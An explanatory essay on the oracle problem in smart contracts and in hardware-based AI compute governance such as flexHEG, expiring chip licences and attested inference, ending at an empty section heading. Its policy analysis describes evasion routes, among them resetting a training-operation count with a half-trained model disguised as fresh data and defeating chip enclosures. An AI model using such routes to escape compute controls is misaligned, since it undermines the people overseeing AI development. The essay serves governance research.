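# Tamper-proof enforcement and the inputs it depends on in AI oversight

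## What does a tamper-proof enforcer guarantee, and what does it take on trust?

A tamper-proof enforcer is a mechanism that applies a rule automatically, and no party can make it do otherwise. The best-studied examples are blockchain programs that move money when a condition is met, and engineers have also proposed computer chips that won't run without permission. Such mechanisms appeal to people who don't trust each other, or who don't trust any official to apply a rule evenly. Some proposals for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) rely on this appeal, since AI companies and governments have reasons to doubt one another's word. But an enforcer acts on reports about the world, which someone or something outside it has to supply.

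Flight-delay insurance is a simple example of a tamper-proof enforcer that relies on outside data. In September 2017 the French insurer AXA launched Fizzy, which compensated passengers whose flights ran more than two hours late. Laurent Benichou, a research director at AXA, explained how it worked in an interview for *French insurer adds fizz to flight delay cover* (Sit, 2017). AXA recorded each purchase on Ethereum, a public blockchain, which is a ledger copied across thousands of computers. A program on Ethereum received data from global air traffic databases and triggered the payment as soon as the data showed a delay of more than two hours. Passengers didn't have to file a claim, and no AXA employee decided whether to pay. Benichou said that AXA had "delegated the compensation decision to an independent network".

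The program is a smart contract, which is code on a blockchain that moves money or rights automatically when its conditions are met. *Smart contracts* (De Filippi, Wray and Sileno, 2021) describes such code as taking parameters from incoming transactions, processing them with a deterministic algorithm, and producing a new transaction or changing its own memory. In Fizzy, the smart contract was the enforcer, the flight-data service was its oracle, and the reported delay was its input. An oracle is a person, service or device that gives an enforcer a fact it cannot observe itself. AXA later dropped Fizzy and blamed missed commercial targets and weak demand, according to Artificial Lawyer's *AXA Scraps Fizzy Insurance Smart Contract…But Still Interested in the Tech* (2020), so Fizzy illustrates the design, not a failure caused by false data.

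### Why a blockchain cannot look up a fact

The contract needs a go-between, even though flight times are on the web, because of how a blockchain keeps its computers, or nodes, in agreement. Many nodes run the same contract code independently, and all of them must reach the same result. Suppose each node queried an airline's website. One might get a delay of 1 hour 58 minutes at six o'clock, and another might get 2 hours 3 minutes a little later. The first would withhold the money and the second would pay, leaving two versions of the ledger. Ethereum's developer page *Oracles* makes the same point with a currency price that changes between queries, and adds that the price service might shut down or be hacked. Contract code therefore works only from data already on the chain, which is enough to establish whether the right key signed a transaction or whether an account holds enough money.

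In *From Reality Keys to Oraclize*, a history reconstructed from interviews, emails and forum posts, Caldarelli (2023) found that Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, had warned early on that the chain could split if outside data differed between nodes.

An oracle avoids this difficulty by looking the fact up once, off the chain, and writing the answer into a transaction, so that every node reads the same recorded figure. Ethereum Blog's *Ethereum and Oracles* (2014) noted that a few oracles can agree on the result of a web request much more easily than an entire blockchain can. However, the nodes agree only that the oracle sent "2 hours 3 minutes". They don't check whether the aircraft was actually that late, so a wrong figure enters the permanent record as securely as a right one.

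### The guarantee and the aim

Write S for the specification, the rule as it stands in the enforcer's code, and r for the report that reaches it. The enforcer guarantees that

action = S(r).

In the flight policy, r is the delay shown in the feed, and S(r) is "pay" if r exceeds two hours and "do not pay" otherwise. If the machinery is sound, neither the insurer nor the passenger can change the result for a given r. This guarantee is useful, especially to a customer who expects an insurer to stall.

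People want something else from the policy, though. Write w for the state of the world and G for their aim, the action they would choose if they knew everything relevant about w. They want

action = G(w).

The way an enforcer is built does not guarantee that S(r) equals G(w). In *Oracle for Smart Cities*, an MIT working paper on flight-delay insurance, Fok, Adams and colleagues wrote that the code "does not determine the actual truth of the matter" and decides by the programmer's formula. For the two to be equal, those relying on the enforcer need a good input, a good specification, enough coverage and the right people controlling the rule.

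**Input.** If an aircraft lands three hours late but the feed shows forty minutes, the contract correctly follows its own rule and does not pay out. The size of an error matters less than whether it moves the reported delay across the payment threshold. A feed that is off by an hour does no harm when the flight was five hours late, but a single second can decide a case near the threshold. Fok and colleagues imagine two honest sources, each accurate to within a second, that record delays of 2:00:01 and 1:59:59. Only the first triggers payment. Someone must choose beforehand whether to go by majority, average, weighted vote or unanimity, and a majority vote cannot resolve a disagreement between two equally credible sources.

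Adding more reporters may not help when reports are dishonest. Fok and colleagues also consider a contract that asks passengers when they landed. Every insured passenger gains by reporting a delay, so if everyone on board has bought the policy, they will all report one whether or not the flight was late. Fok and colleagues suggest letting other people bet that the flight will arrive on time, so that someone gains from each answer.

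*Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (Caldarelli and Ornaghi, 2025) divides the path from event to contract into the data source, the communication channel and the contract, all of which have to work. Cryptography can do much to protect the channel. *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (Beniiche, 2020) describes a service called Provable, formerly Oraclize, which sends each piece of data with a proof that it came unaltered from a named source, and concludes that this "elegantly solves the oracle problem". Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, disagrees because data can arrive unaltered and still be false. The flight example supports this objection, since a perfect proof that the airline's database showed forty minutes would not settle the passenger's complaint that the database was wrong.

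Using several oracles lowers the risk that one bad source decides the outcome, but Beniiche grants that this spreads trust among the participants without eliminating it. Trust may also be spread less widely than it appears, since Caldarelli and Ornaghi observe that one company usually manages the contract behind an oracle advertised as decentralized.

**Specification.** A rule can miss its purpose even when the report it relies on is perfect. Insurers call this basis risk, meaning that the payout may not match the loss or may not be triggered at all. *Collaborative and parametric insurance on the Ethereum blockchain* (Goffard and Loisel, 2024) presents a prototype that pays a fixed sum if rainfall on a given day passes a threshold. One example sets the threshold at 10 millimetres in Strasbourg, using rainfall data from the station at the city's airport. A market trader in the centre could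 lose a day's sales to a storm that missed the airport and receive no payout.

The flight policy has the same weakness. A passenger who lands 1 hour 55 minutes late and misses the last train home gets no money, while one who lands 2 hours 5 minutes late with nowhere to be gets the full amount. If the aim is to compensate for the harm a delay causes, S gives the wrong result for both, and moving the threshold only changes which passengers are affected. No redrafting of S can fix this if two states of the world, w₁ and w₂, produce the same report r but G(w₁) and G(w₂) are different actions. S(r) is one action, so it must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. A feed that carries only minutes of delay has no information about missed trains. The insurer could add rail bookings to the feed, which would mean trusting one more input, or bring back a human assessor. Goffard and Loisel mention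 a hybrid in which an automatic payment is followed by a conventional claims assessment.

**Coverage** is the share of the relevant activity that an enforcer can observe. Fizzy began with flights between Paris Charles de Gaulle and the United States, so if a passenger was delayed on another route, the contract received no report r and S never ran. Fok and colleagues quote an account of Fizzy's contracts by Alexandre Clement, who found air traffic data "not 100% available nor clean". The project had to test which flights were eligible. Potential business partners disliked this because a traditional insurer would have covered every flight and left the customer to prove the delay.

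Gaps of this sort are more serious when the party under scrutiny chooses what to record than when they arise by accident. *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications* (Caldarelli, 2022) examines an Italian dairy company that put product records on a blockchain to prove where its cheese came from. Caldarelli thought it improbable that any producer would voluntarily upload a provenance problem that would damage its image. Such a ledger could therefore mislead by omission even if every entry were true. To address this, the dairy registered only products that an independent certification body had approved, which shifts the trust to the certifier and leaves uncertified cheese off the record.

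**Control of the rule.** Descriptions of smart contracts often stress that nobody can alter the code after its release. Mik's *Smart Contracts and the "Oracle Problem" in the Context of InsurTech* describes that promise but warns that fulfilling it depends on solving several technical problems. Designers also allow some changes deliberately. In Goffard and Loisel's prototype, the contract's owner may update its parameters on the recommendation of a board of investors, which is sensible for an insurer whose first risk estimates prove wrong. But if a flight-delay contract had a similar provision, its threshold could be raised from two hours to four, and the enforcer would apply the new threshold just as strictly. The guarantee is then only that action = Sₜ(r), where Sₜ is the rule in force at time t. Permission to change the rule normally belongs to whoever holds a certain cryptographic key,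 so a thief who steals the key can rewrite the rule without breaking the enforcer.

### The oracle problem and its history

The dependence of an enforcer that nobody need trust on an information source that somebody must trust has come to be known as the oracle problem. The word "oracle" reached blockchains through Mike Hearn, an early Bitcoin developer. Hearn, in *Contract*, a page on the Bitcoin Wiki, took the case of a man who wants his grandson to inherit his coins when he dies. Bitcoin's nodes "cannot measure arbitrary conditions", and death is one of them. Hearn's solution was a server holding one of the two keys needed to release the money, which would sign once it had established that the man was dead. Caldarelli's history dates this addition to 25 July 2011 and reports that Hearn borrowed the term from cryptography. (It has other meanings that do not apply here: in complexity theory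 an oracle is an imaginary black box that answers certain questions instantly, in software testing it is whatever determines if a program behaved correctly, and an "oracle AI" is a hypothetical AI system confined to answering questions.)

Hearn proposed that users check for this weakness by regularly sending the server test requests indistinguishable from real ones, which could catch it giving wrong answers. He left open the research question of how to test a condition that had not yet come true. This is an awkward gap, since the grandfather's death is such a condition. Gavin Andresen, another early Bitcoin developer, called the use of outside data "cheating" but admitted that all the interesting complex contracts he could think of required it. Reality Keys, the first working service, opened in early 2014, and its own team looked up and published the answers.

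The phrase "oracle problem" seems to come from a Reddit post that a user called Dalovindj wrote before Ethereum's launch. *Understanding the Blockchain Oracle Problem* (Caldarelli, 2020) traced it there, and also cited a systematic review of 142 journal papers on real-world uses of blockchains. Only about 21 of those papers (15%) considered the role of oracles, and fewer than 10% pointed out the limits that the oracle problem imposes. This suggests that most authors writing about practical uses of blockchains gave little thought to where the facts would come from, though it does not prove that the systems they proposed were unsound.

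Nick Szabo, who devised the idea of smart contracts, made the underlying argument before Bitcoin existed. In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, Szabo (2001) held that whenever the design of a security protocol assumes a "trusted third party", it introduces a security hole that somebody will have to plug by other means. His example was the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. They charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the security software itself cost a few dollars, and their identity checks were more vulnerable to failure than the protocol was. Szabo endorsed other researchers' suggestion to replace the verb "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". For Fizzy, "the passenger trusts the air traffic database" becomes "the passenger is vulnerable to the air traffic database", which is more informative. Szabo did not think designers could eliminate every such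 assumption. He advised listing them, stating what each party is and is not expected to do, and estimating what each one costs.

Some of these vulnerabilities are small. Caldarelli's 2020 review concluded that the oracle problem affects a system less when the system is already trustworthy. Few passengers, for example, suspect an aviation authority of falsifying landing times. But existing trust also weakens the case for the enforcer. Fok and colleagues doubted that customers buying from a reputable insurer would gain enough from a blockchain to justify its cost over an ordinary database. A tamper-proof contract is most useful when people trust the source of the facts but not the party applying the rule. People who trust both hardly need the contract, and people who trust neither would still have to worry about the data.

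### Remote attestation and hardware gates

Computer hardware can itself supply an input through remote attestation, in which a chip sends a distant party a signed report stating what hardware it is and what software it started. The report identifies the software by its measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, and the recipient compares this with the fingerprint of the expected program. Often the program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor meant to keep even the computer's operator from reading or changing what happens inside. By 2005, a revised version of Szabo's essay on trusted third parties recommended attestation as a way for customers to check the code on a company's server, and noted that they would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. This helps because the manufacturer and the operator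 are separate parties. In the notation above, an attestation is a report r about a machine. It can establish that a flight-data service is running the agreed program, but not that the landing times fed into that program are right.

A hardware gate is an enforcer, a mechanism in or around a chip that permits, limits or blocks the chip's use according to a rule. A financed car that will not start when the borrower falls behind on the loan works in a similar way. Szabo called this arrangement a "smart lien" and expected owners to resist it strongly. The car starts only if the lender's system reports that payments are up to date, so a clerk who credits a payment to the wrong account can strand a borrower who has paid on time. A gate on an AI chip might similarly require a valid licence or an acceptable attestation before the chip would run at full speed. Unlike a smart contract on a public blockchain,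 which thousands of computers in different hands execute, a gate sits inside a single device, and whoever has custody of that device can try to open it.

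## Which proposals for overseeing AI rely on such enforcers?

Most proposals of this kind put the enforcer in or beside the chips that train and run AI models. Inspectors can count chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy across borders. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that a few companies dominate the chip supply chain. As of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected. Many of the proposed rules set a limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations used to train a model, because models trained with more of them have generally been more capable.

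### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, and ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned a three-part study of it. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second, smaller processor.

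This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so all data and instructions pass through it. It can record the chip's work, sign statements about it and block it. The box, or secure enclosure, protects both processors from whoever has custody of them. If someone breaks in, the enclosure erases the secret key that the device signs with, and it can also permanently disable the AI chip. The rules are part of the device's firmware (its built-in low-level software), which the device replaces only if the new version has the right signatures.

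Owners could use a flexHEG only to prove things about their work, and governments would then have to deal with violators by other means. If enforcement is switched on, the flexHEG becomes a hardware gate.

Dalrymple originally imagined a gate that would need almost nothing from outside. It would check every rule by itself and send no information to any authority, and nobody would have to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, concluded that early versions could not work this way. A chip searching for weaknesses in a computer system does the same calculations whether its user means to fix the weaknesses or exploit them. Many safety properties of advanced models are not defined precisely enough to check automatically. Trusting a new enclosure without inspecting some of the devices would also be rash, and inspectors need a register of where the devices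 are.

### From an agreed rule to a refused job

Suppose several states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The steps below combine the rule-making scheme described in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) with the operation counter sketched in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). Italics mark each fact or decision that comes from outside the chip.

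1. The states settle on the limit and on which chips must carry the mechanism. They will have to renegotiate as the technology changes. *Outside decision: the limit and the chips it covers.*
2. Programmers turn the agreement into code, and experts from each side review it. *Outside decision: what counts as a single training run, and how to add up its operations.*
3. Factories build the devices and load them with the public keys of the approvers, the major states or blocs that must consent to any rule. A public key lets a device check a signature but not forge one. A device can't establish that its own manufacture was honest, so international overseers watch production and test a random sample. If they test a fraction p of all devices, the chance of picking at least one of n compromised devices is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Testing one in a thousand gives a 63% chance of picking at least one from a bad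 batch of 1,000. *Outside fact: that the device is sound.*
4. Every approver signs the firmware containing the rule, and any of them can refuse. *Outside decision: the signatures.*
5. The operator installs the firmware, and the guarantee processor checks the signatures against its stored keys. The firmware expires after, say, three months by an onboard clock. The device then locks unless the approvers have signed a replacement or enough of them have extended the old version. *Outside decision: renewal.*
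6. A training job begins. The guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip, but a large job is spread over thousands of chips. Each device therefore attaches to the data it sends a record of the operations that went into them. The receiving device checks that the record came from a genuine flexHEG by looking up the sender's public key in a table, which the manufacturer or an international service maintains. *Outside facts: the other devices' counts and the table of genuine devices.*
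7. Some data arrive from outside the network. A developer could present a half-trained model as fresh data and so restart the count at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect incoming data and vouch for them, or that the device accept only data that an auditor first saw months earlier. With a three-month delay, they estimate, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in instalments of 10²⁶ would take at least 30 months. *Outside fact: the auditor's word on what the data are, or how old they are.*
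8. The count reaches 10²⁶, and the guarantee processor blocks the next operation. Nothing from outside enters at this step.

If the states exempted models that had passed a safety test, the test result would be another input. Even without such an exemption, the device by itself only checks signatures, counts its own chip's operations and compares a total with a limit. The accuracy of that total depends on how well the factory overseers, the auditors and whoever keeps the table of keys do their work.

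The device also has no effect on chips that lack the mechanism. To find those chips, Aarne and Petrie rely on a register of chips, data centres and chip factories, on random inspections, and on intelligence agencies looking for secret facilities. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would remain, but argue that the rules could still be enforced on the most powerful models because these need the most chips.

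### Licences that run out

Offline licensing enforces the simpler rule that a chip stops or slows down once its licence runs out. O'Gara and colleagues describe a scheme that Gabriel Kulp and others at the RAND Corporation proposed in 2024 and that James Petrie worked out in more detail the same year. The licence is a signed file that permits a set amount of work. The chip checks the signature, a device number that prevents two chips from sharing a licence, and a serial number that prevents the owner from reusing one. A meter then counts the work. Petrie favoured counting clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, because they are fairly easy to track and give a reasonable estimate of training operations. The owner can load the file from a physical medium, so the scheme also works for chips with no internet connection.

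An expiring licence is harder to evade than a remote "off" command. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command. Blocking messages doesn't keep a licensed chip running, because the chip stops when no message arrives. Petrie and colleagues call such licences the only reliable way to build a remote off switch.

The chip gets no information about why a licence was or wasn't granted. A regulator might grant one after auditing the company or checking where its chips are, but the chip receives only a valid signature or none. In the earlier notation, the report r shows only that someone with the right key has signed. If a company deceives the regulator into granting a licence, its chips will run just as an honest company's would.

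A related commercial product, Intel On Demand, already requires customers to buy licences before they can use certain features of Intel's processors. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt large training runs. They cite Petrie's 2024 estimate that a firmware version of such licensing for AI chips could be ready within a year, but rate its resistance to tampering as low. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether existing start-up checks on firmware would protect such a scheme, and how a regulator would handle licences for hundreds of thousands of chips.

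Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, suggested an international variant in the essay *d/acc: one year later* in January 2025. Industrial-scale AI hardware would keep running only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not name any device, so the bodies could not authorize one machine without authorizing all of them. Buterin also suggested requiring proof that the bodies had published the signatures on a blockchain. The scheme was meant to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Buterin preferred to begin with legal liability and offered the scheme in case that proved too weak.

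Signature-gated chips would prevent the bodies from favouring an ally or singling out a rival. The bodies would still have to decide whether the danger justified stopping everyone, and the hardware could not check their judgement. If all three bodies must sign, any one of them can halt the world's AI hardware by not signing. Aarne and Petrie consider the opposite arrangement for ordinary licences, in which a signature from any one of several major states is enough, so shutting down a device requires all of them to agree. Buterin's essay describes signature-gated chips only briefly and does not include a hardware design.

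### Limits on how chips may connect

Developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed, so another option is to limit the connections between chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In a "fixed set", the chips in a pod communicate quickly with one another but have only a slow link to anything outside the pod. With an adjustable cap, each chip has a cryptographic identity and can exchange data with only a limited number of other chips. A regulator can raise or lower that limit.

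A fixed set needs few inputs once it is running because the builder has already decided which chips belong together, but this also makes it rigid. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, so someone has to be able to authorize replacements without letting in extra chips. An adjustable cap is more flexible but needs a signed instruction from the regulator and reliable identities for all the connected chips. Both are hard to apply to a whole cluster because a chip or network card usually has information only about its immediate neighbours. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic between chips and controlling who receives the keys.

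A more basic difficulty is that the rule assumes large training runs need fast connections. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which distributed training achieved comparable model performance with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required. They advocate a pause, but expect connection limits to become less useful as these methods improve. Limits based on cables and other data-centre equipment might be ready in under a year, according to a 2024 estimate they cite, but limits inside the chips would probably take several years.

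### Attested inference

The proposals so far mostly restrict training. Attested inference applies after training, and allows only an approved model with its approved safety filters to answer users' requests. The chip sends a regulator or customer a signed attestation of the software it has started. To check the attestation, the recipient needs a list of approved measurements, which a regulator or developer must compile, and the manufacturer's assurance that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.

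An attestation enforces a rule only if something the operator wants depends on it. Petrie and Aarne point out that a trusted execution environment makes records harder to falsify but does not stop a developer from running other software. Petrie and colleagues propose "controlled deployment", in which the hardware encrypts a trained model so that only approved devices running the required safeguards can decrypt it. An operator who removed the filters could then no longer use the model. However, a matching measurement shows only which filter is installed and does not show how well it works.

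This proposal can draw on existing products. O'Gara and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 chip has hardware to encrypt data passing between it and the main processor. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's protected mode was in early access in April 2025 and worked only within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that most protected environments still run on general-purpose processors. In one set of tests, graphics processors were on average 12 times faster than these. Gomes considers the approach workable now for smaller models but not yet for the largest.

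### Provably compliant hardware

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed hardware that acts only when it receives a mathematical proof that the action meets a formal specification. A proof can be very hard to find, but a short program can check it line by line. People therefore wouldn't need to trust the source of the proof, even if a powerful AI system with unknown aims wrote it. Their examples include AI systems that work only in certain places or stop working after a set time.

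Such hardware would address whether a program does what its specification requires, which the other proposals mostly leave to code review. It would not show that the specification captures what people want. A proof also starts from premises about the physical world. Suppose a machine comes with a proof that it will run only inside one country. The proof can establish that the software stops whenever the location reading is outside that country, but somebody or something has to supply that reading as an input.

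Tegmark and Omohundro argued that AI would soon make proofs on this scale feasible, and they set out problems for researchers to solve first. Engineers working on the other proposals expect less. O'Gara and colleagues think it is probably unfeasible to prove how every software component behaves under all relevant conditions, although they would like proofs for the most critical ones. Aarne and Petrie say physical defences are much less suited to formal proof than software or chip logic. This is a problem when the device is in its owner's custody.

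### The case for mechanizing

Petrie and colleagues argue that the machinery is useful even though so many people are still involved, because ordinary enforcement works by threatening punishment and some actors don't respond to threats. A terrorist group may not care about punishment, and a powerful state may be able to resist it. A working gate prevents the forbidden job whatever the operator intends. It also makes a promise harder to withdraw, because a state that changed its mind could not by itself rewrite the rule on its existing chips.

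Mechanization can also protect secrets. If a company had to prove its compliance by opening its code and training records to inspectors, rivals might learn how to build the same model. A guarantee processor could do the arithmetic inside the enclosure and release only the conclusion, for example that training a model took fewer than a stated number of FLOP. A neutral inspector could do this too, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers would agree on one. Hardware might be easier to agree on if each side could examine the design. If that isn't enough, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor, and that the device lock if the processors' outputs differ. Each bloc's processor would then block the other bloc from exploiting a hidden flaw in its own.

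These are good reasons to have hardware that produces trustworthy reports. They are weaker reasons to let the hardware enforce the rule, and Aarne and Petrie themselves have doubts about that. They model two powers that have agreed to restrain AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning an unrestrained race is worth V, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and q is the chance that the first side to cheat would otherwise win, neither side gains by cheating as long as

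V × (1 − c) × q < 1.

With V = 1.5 and c = 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if q is above about 0.74. With V = 2, the threshold drops to about 0.56. The values are rough guesses, so the inequality is more useful for comparing agreements than for predicting what states would do.

Automatic enforcement can raise q. If one side secretly gets around the gate, the other side's chips keep obeying the rule, and the cheater may build a long lead. Under an agreement based only on verification, the honest side can respond as soon as it detects the violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification alone would probably be more stable, although its collapse could set off a very fast race, since everyone would already have unrestricted chips. This argument depends on quick detection, and they think a gate would be safer if a cheater could do decisive damage within hours.

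### Readiness

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that deployment could take two to four years if engineers could add the mechanism to existing hardware or install it through firmware. They estimated that building it into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start work, with one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development. They also judged that state-backed attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures now available.

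In 2026 Gomes still described flexHEG as a proposal and thought adoption was a greater obstacle than engineering. Nvidia dominates the design of advanced AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture, so adoption depends largely on these two companies. Chips already in data centres would also stay in use for years with few or no guarantees.

| Proposal | Rule | Main inputs | Who supplies them | Readiness |
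|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Block jobs that break an agreed, updatable rule | Signed rules and renewals; operation counts; origin of outside data; soundness of the device | Approver states; other devices; auditors; factory overseers | Proposal in 2026; 2–4 years if added to existing hardware, 3.7–7.9 if built into new chips |
| Offline licensing | Stop or slow the chip when its licence runs out | Signed licence; meter reading | Regulator or other licence provider; the chip's meter | Firmware version within a year, by a 2024 estimate, with low tamper resistance |
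| Signature-gated chips | Stop all industrial AI hardware unless three bodies sign each week | Three current signatures | International bodies | Idea in a 2025 essay |
| Interconnect limits | Cap the number of connected chips or the speed of their links | Chip identities; permitted number or list of chips | Manufacturer; regulator; data-centre builder | Equipment-based version in under a year, by a 2024 estimate; several years inside chips |
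| Attested inference | Run only the approved model with its approved filters | Measurement; list of approved measurements; proof that the chip is genuine | The chip; regulator or developer; manufacturer | Parts on sale; workable for smaller models in 2026 |
| Provably compliant hardware | Act only on a valid proof that the action meets the specification | Proof; specification; facts about the physical world | Developer or AI system; rule-makers; sensors and other outside sources | Research programme |

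## How do automatic contracts go wrong when a price feed is false?

The chip-based proposals are mostly designs, so they have little record of failure to examine, but blockchain lending contracts have a long one. For years these contracts have acted on reported prices with large sums at stake, and users have lost money because a price was abnormal, manipulated or late, even though the contracts ran as coded.

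### How a lending contract uses a price

Depositors put cryptocurrency into a shared pool, and anyone may borrow from it after giving the contract another asset as collateral. The contract cannot sue a borrower who disappears, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan. *ACon²* (Park, Bastani and Kim, 2022) gives an example in which the collateral must be worth at least 150% of the loan. If ether, Ethereum's currency, trades at $400, a borrower who deposits 375 ether, worth $150,000, can borrow up to $100,000.

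Say the borrower has deposited c units of collateral and owes d units of the borrowed asset. The feed gives their prices as p₁ and p₂, and the required ratio is k. The contract leaves the loan alone as long as

c × p₁ ≥ k × d × p₂.

When the inequality fails, the contract lets any outsider repay debt for the borrower and take collateral in exchange, at a discount that gives them a reason to do so. This is called liquidation, and it protects depositors if it happens while the collateral still covers the debt.

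The blockchain holds the collateral amount c, the debt d and the threshold k, but both prices usually come from a feed. If the collateral price p₁ is too high, people can borrow more than their collateral is worth and not repay, and the depositors bear the loss. If p₁ is too low, or the price of the borrowed asset p₂ is too high, a sound loan fails the test and the borrower loses collateral.

### Compound, November 2020

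On 26 November 2020, Bitcoin and ether each fell by more than 10%. BitpushNews reported that investors rushed into stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. One of these, DAI, is meant to be worth $1. The rush pushed it as high as $1.30 on Coinbase Pro, the exchange that supplied prices to a lending platform called Compound.

Many of Compound's users had borrowed DAI. Someone with $150,000 of collateral and a debt of 100,000 DAI has a collateral ratio of 150% when DAI costs $1. At $1.30, the same debt counts as $130,000 and the ratio drops to 115%, even if the collateral has kept its value. The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations* reports $88.4 million in liquidations on Compound, based on an analysis of blockchain data, and describes a tracking site's figure of $103 million as inaccurate. BitpushNews counted 124 affected users.

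Borrowers lost less than the $88.4 million, because liquidation also cancelled their debts. A later proposal on Tally, a site where token holders vote on how to run such platforms, gives a better idea of the loss. It would have paid the affected users 6,817,798 DAI from a reserve of 16.4 million, based on Compound's 8% penalty on the 85,222,475 DAI that liquidators had repaid. Even that probably understates the harm, because at the peak, a borrower whose collateral was in another asset gave up about $1.40 of it (1.30 × 1.08) for each DAI of debt repaid, though DAI was supposed to be worth a dollar.

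Compound accepted Coinbase's price only if it was within 20% of a time-averaged price from Uniswap, an exchange run by smart contracts. Critics at the time were therefore only partly right to blame Compound for relying on a single source. With the Uniswap average at $1.00, the check would have rejected any price above $1.20. But the same rush of buyers had made DAI jump on both exchanges, so the second source offered little protection. Once the Uniswap average reached about $1.08, a price of $1.30 could pass.

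According to Tally's newsletter, the system "technically behaved as designed", but its oracle was open to manipulation. The newsletter also pointed to users who had repeatedly borrowed and redeposited DAI to collect rewards, which left a lot of debt exposed to one coin's price.

The report r was true, since somebody had paid $1.30, and S(r) was the correct output of the code. The aim G was to close loans that put depositors at risk, and a brief jump in a coin designed to return to $1 was poor evidence of that risk. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (Hu and Ruan, 2026) describes this kind of weakness as an "assumption mismatch" between what one system guarantees and how another uses it. Coinbase's figure showed what traders were paying on Coinbase at that moment, but Compound's contract used it to value everyone's debt.

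### Mango Markets, October 2022

A single trader can also create an abnormal price on purpose, most easily in a thin market, where little money is available to trade against. Exchanges like Uniswap set prices by formula. A pool holding x tokens and y dollars quotes a price of y/x and keeps the product xy constant. A purchase that increases the dollars in the pool by a fraction f divides the number of tokens by 1 + f, so the price is multiplied by (1 + f)². Leaving out fees, a $100,000 purchase raises the price by about 2% in a pool with $10 million on the dollar side, but quadruples it in a pool with $100,000. A large purchase on a conventional exchange has a similar effect because it uses up the cheapest offers.

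Moving a price like this normally loses money, since the trader buys at inflated prices from people who are happy to sell. It can be profitable if a lending contract elsewhere relies on the price, because the amount the trader can borrow depends on the size of the lending pool, not the size of the thinly traded market. *SoK* (2021), a survey of 17 oracle systems, states that for safety, corrupting the report must cost more than anyone could gain from it. The survey adds that designers can never fully account for the gain, since some of it may come from outside the blockchain.

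Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts, with its own token, MNGO. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate MNGO's price, then borrowed about $110 million of other users' cryptocurrency against the inflated value, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Mango's code valued the collateral at the reported price and lent what its rule allowed. Eisenberg called what he did a "successful and legal trading strategy". About $67 million went back to Mango, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025).

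In April 2024 a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud. Prosecutors then had to decide whether to bring the two vacated charges again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

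The wire fraud charge depended on whether Eisenberg had told Mango anything false. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that pressing its "borrow" button carried an obligation to repay. Prosecutors argued that Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was valuable by pressing the button. The judge answered that the platform "automatically measured the actual value of his collateral", so Eisenberg had not misrepresented anything.

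If other courts accept this reasoning, automatic measurement has a legal drawback. A trader who moves a price that a machine then reads may not have made any statement that could be a lie, unlike a loan applicant who tells a bank that some shares are worth $10 million.

The ruling does not establish that whatever the code permits is lawful. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the judge assessed trades on other platforms by their effect on the wider market and gave no weight to Mango's code.

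Prosecutors appealed the acquittal and filed a brief on 22 December 2025. They argue that "borrow" plainly implies an intent to repay, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio" above zero until they had repaid. They also compare Mango's code to the software banks use to approve loans, and point out that people controlled the code and could change or pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades. This last argument conflicts with descriptions of such platforms as beyond human control, although Mango's operators intervened only after the money had left.

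### Feeds that fail without an attacker

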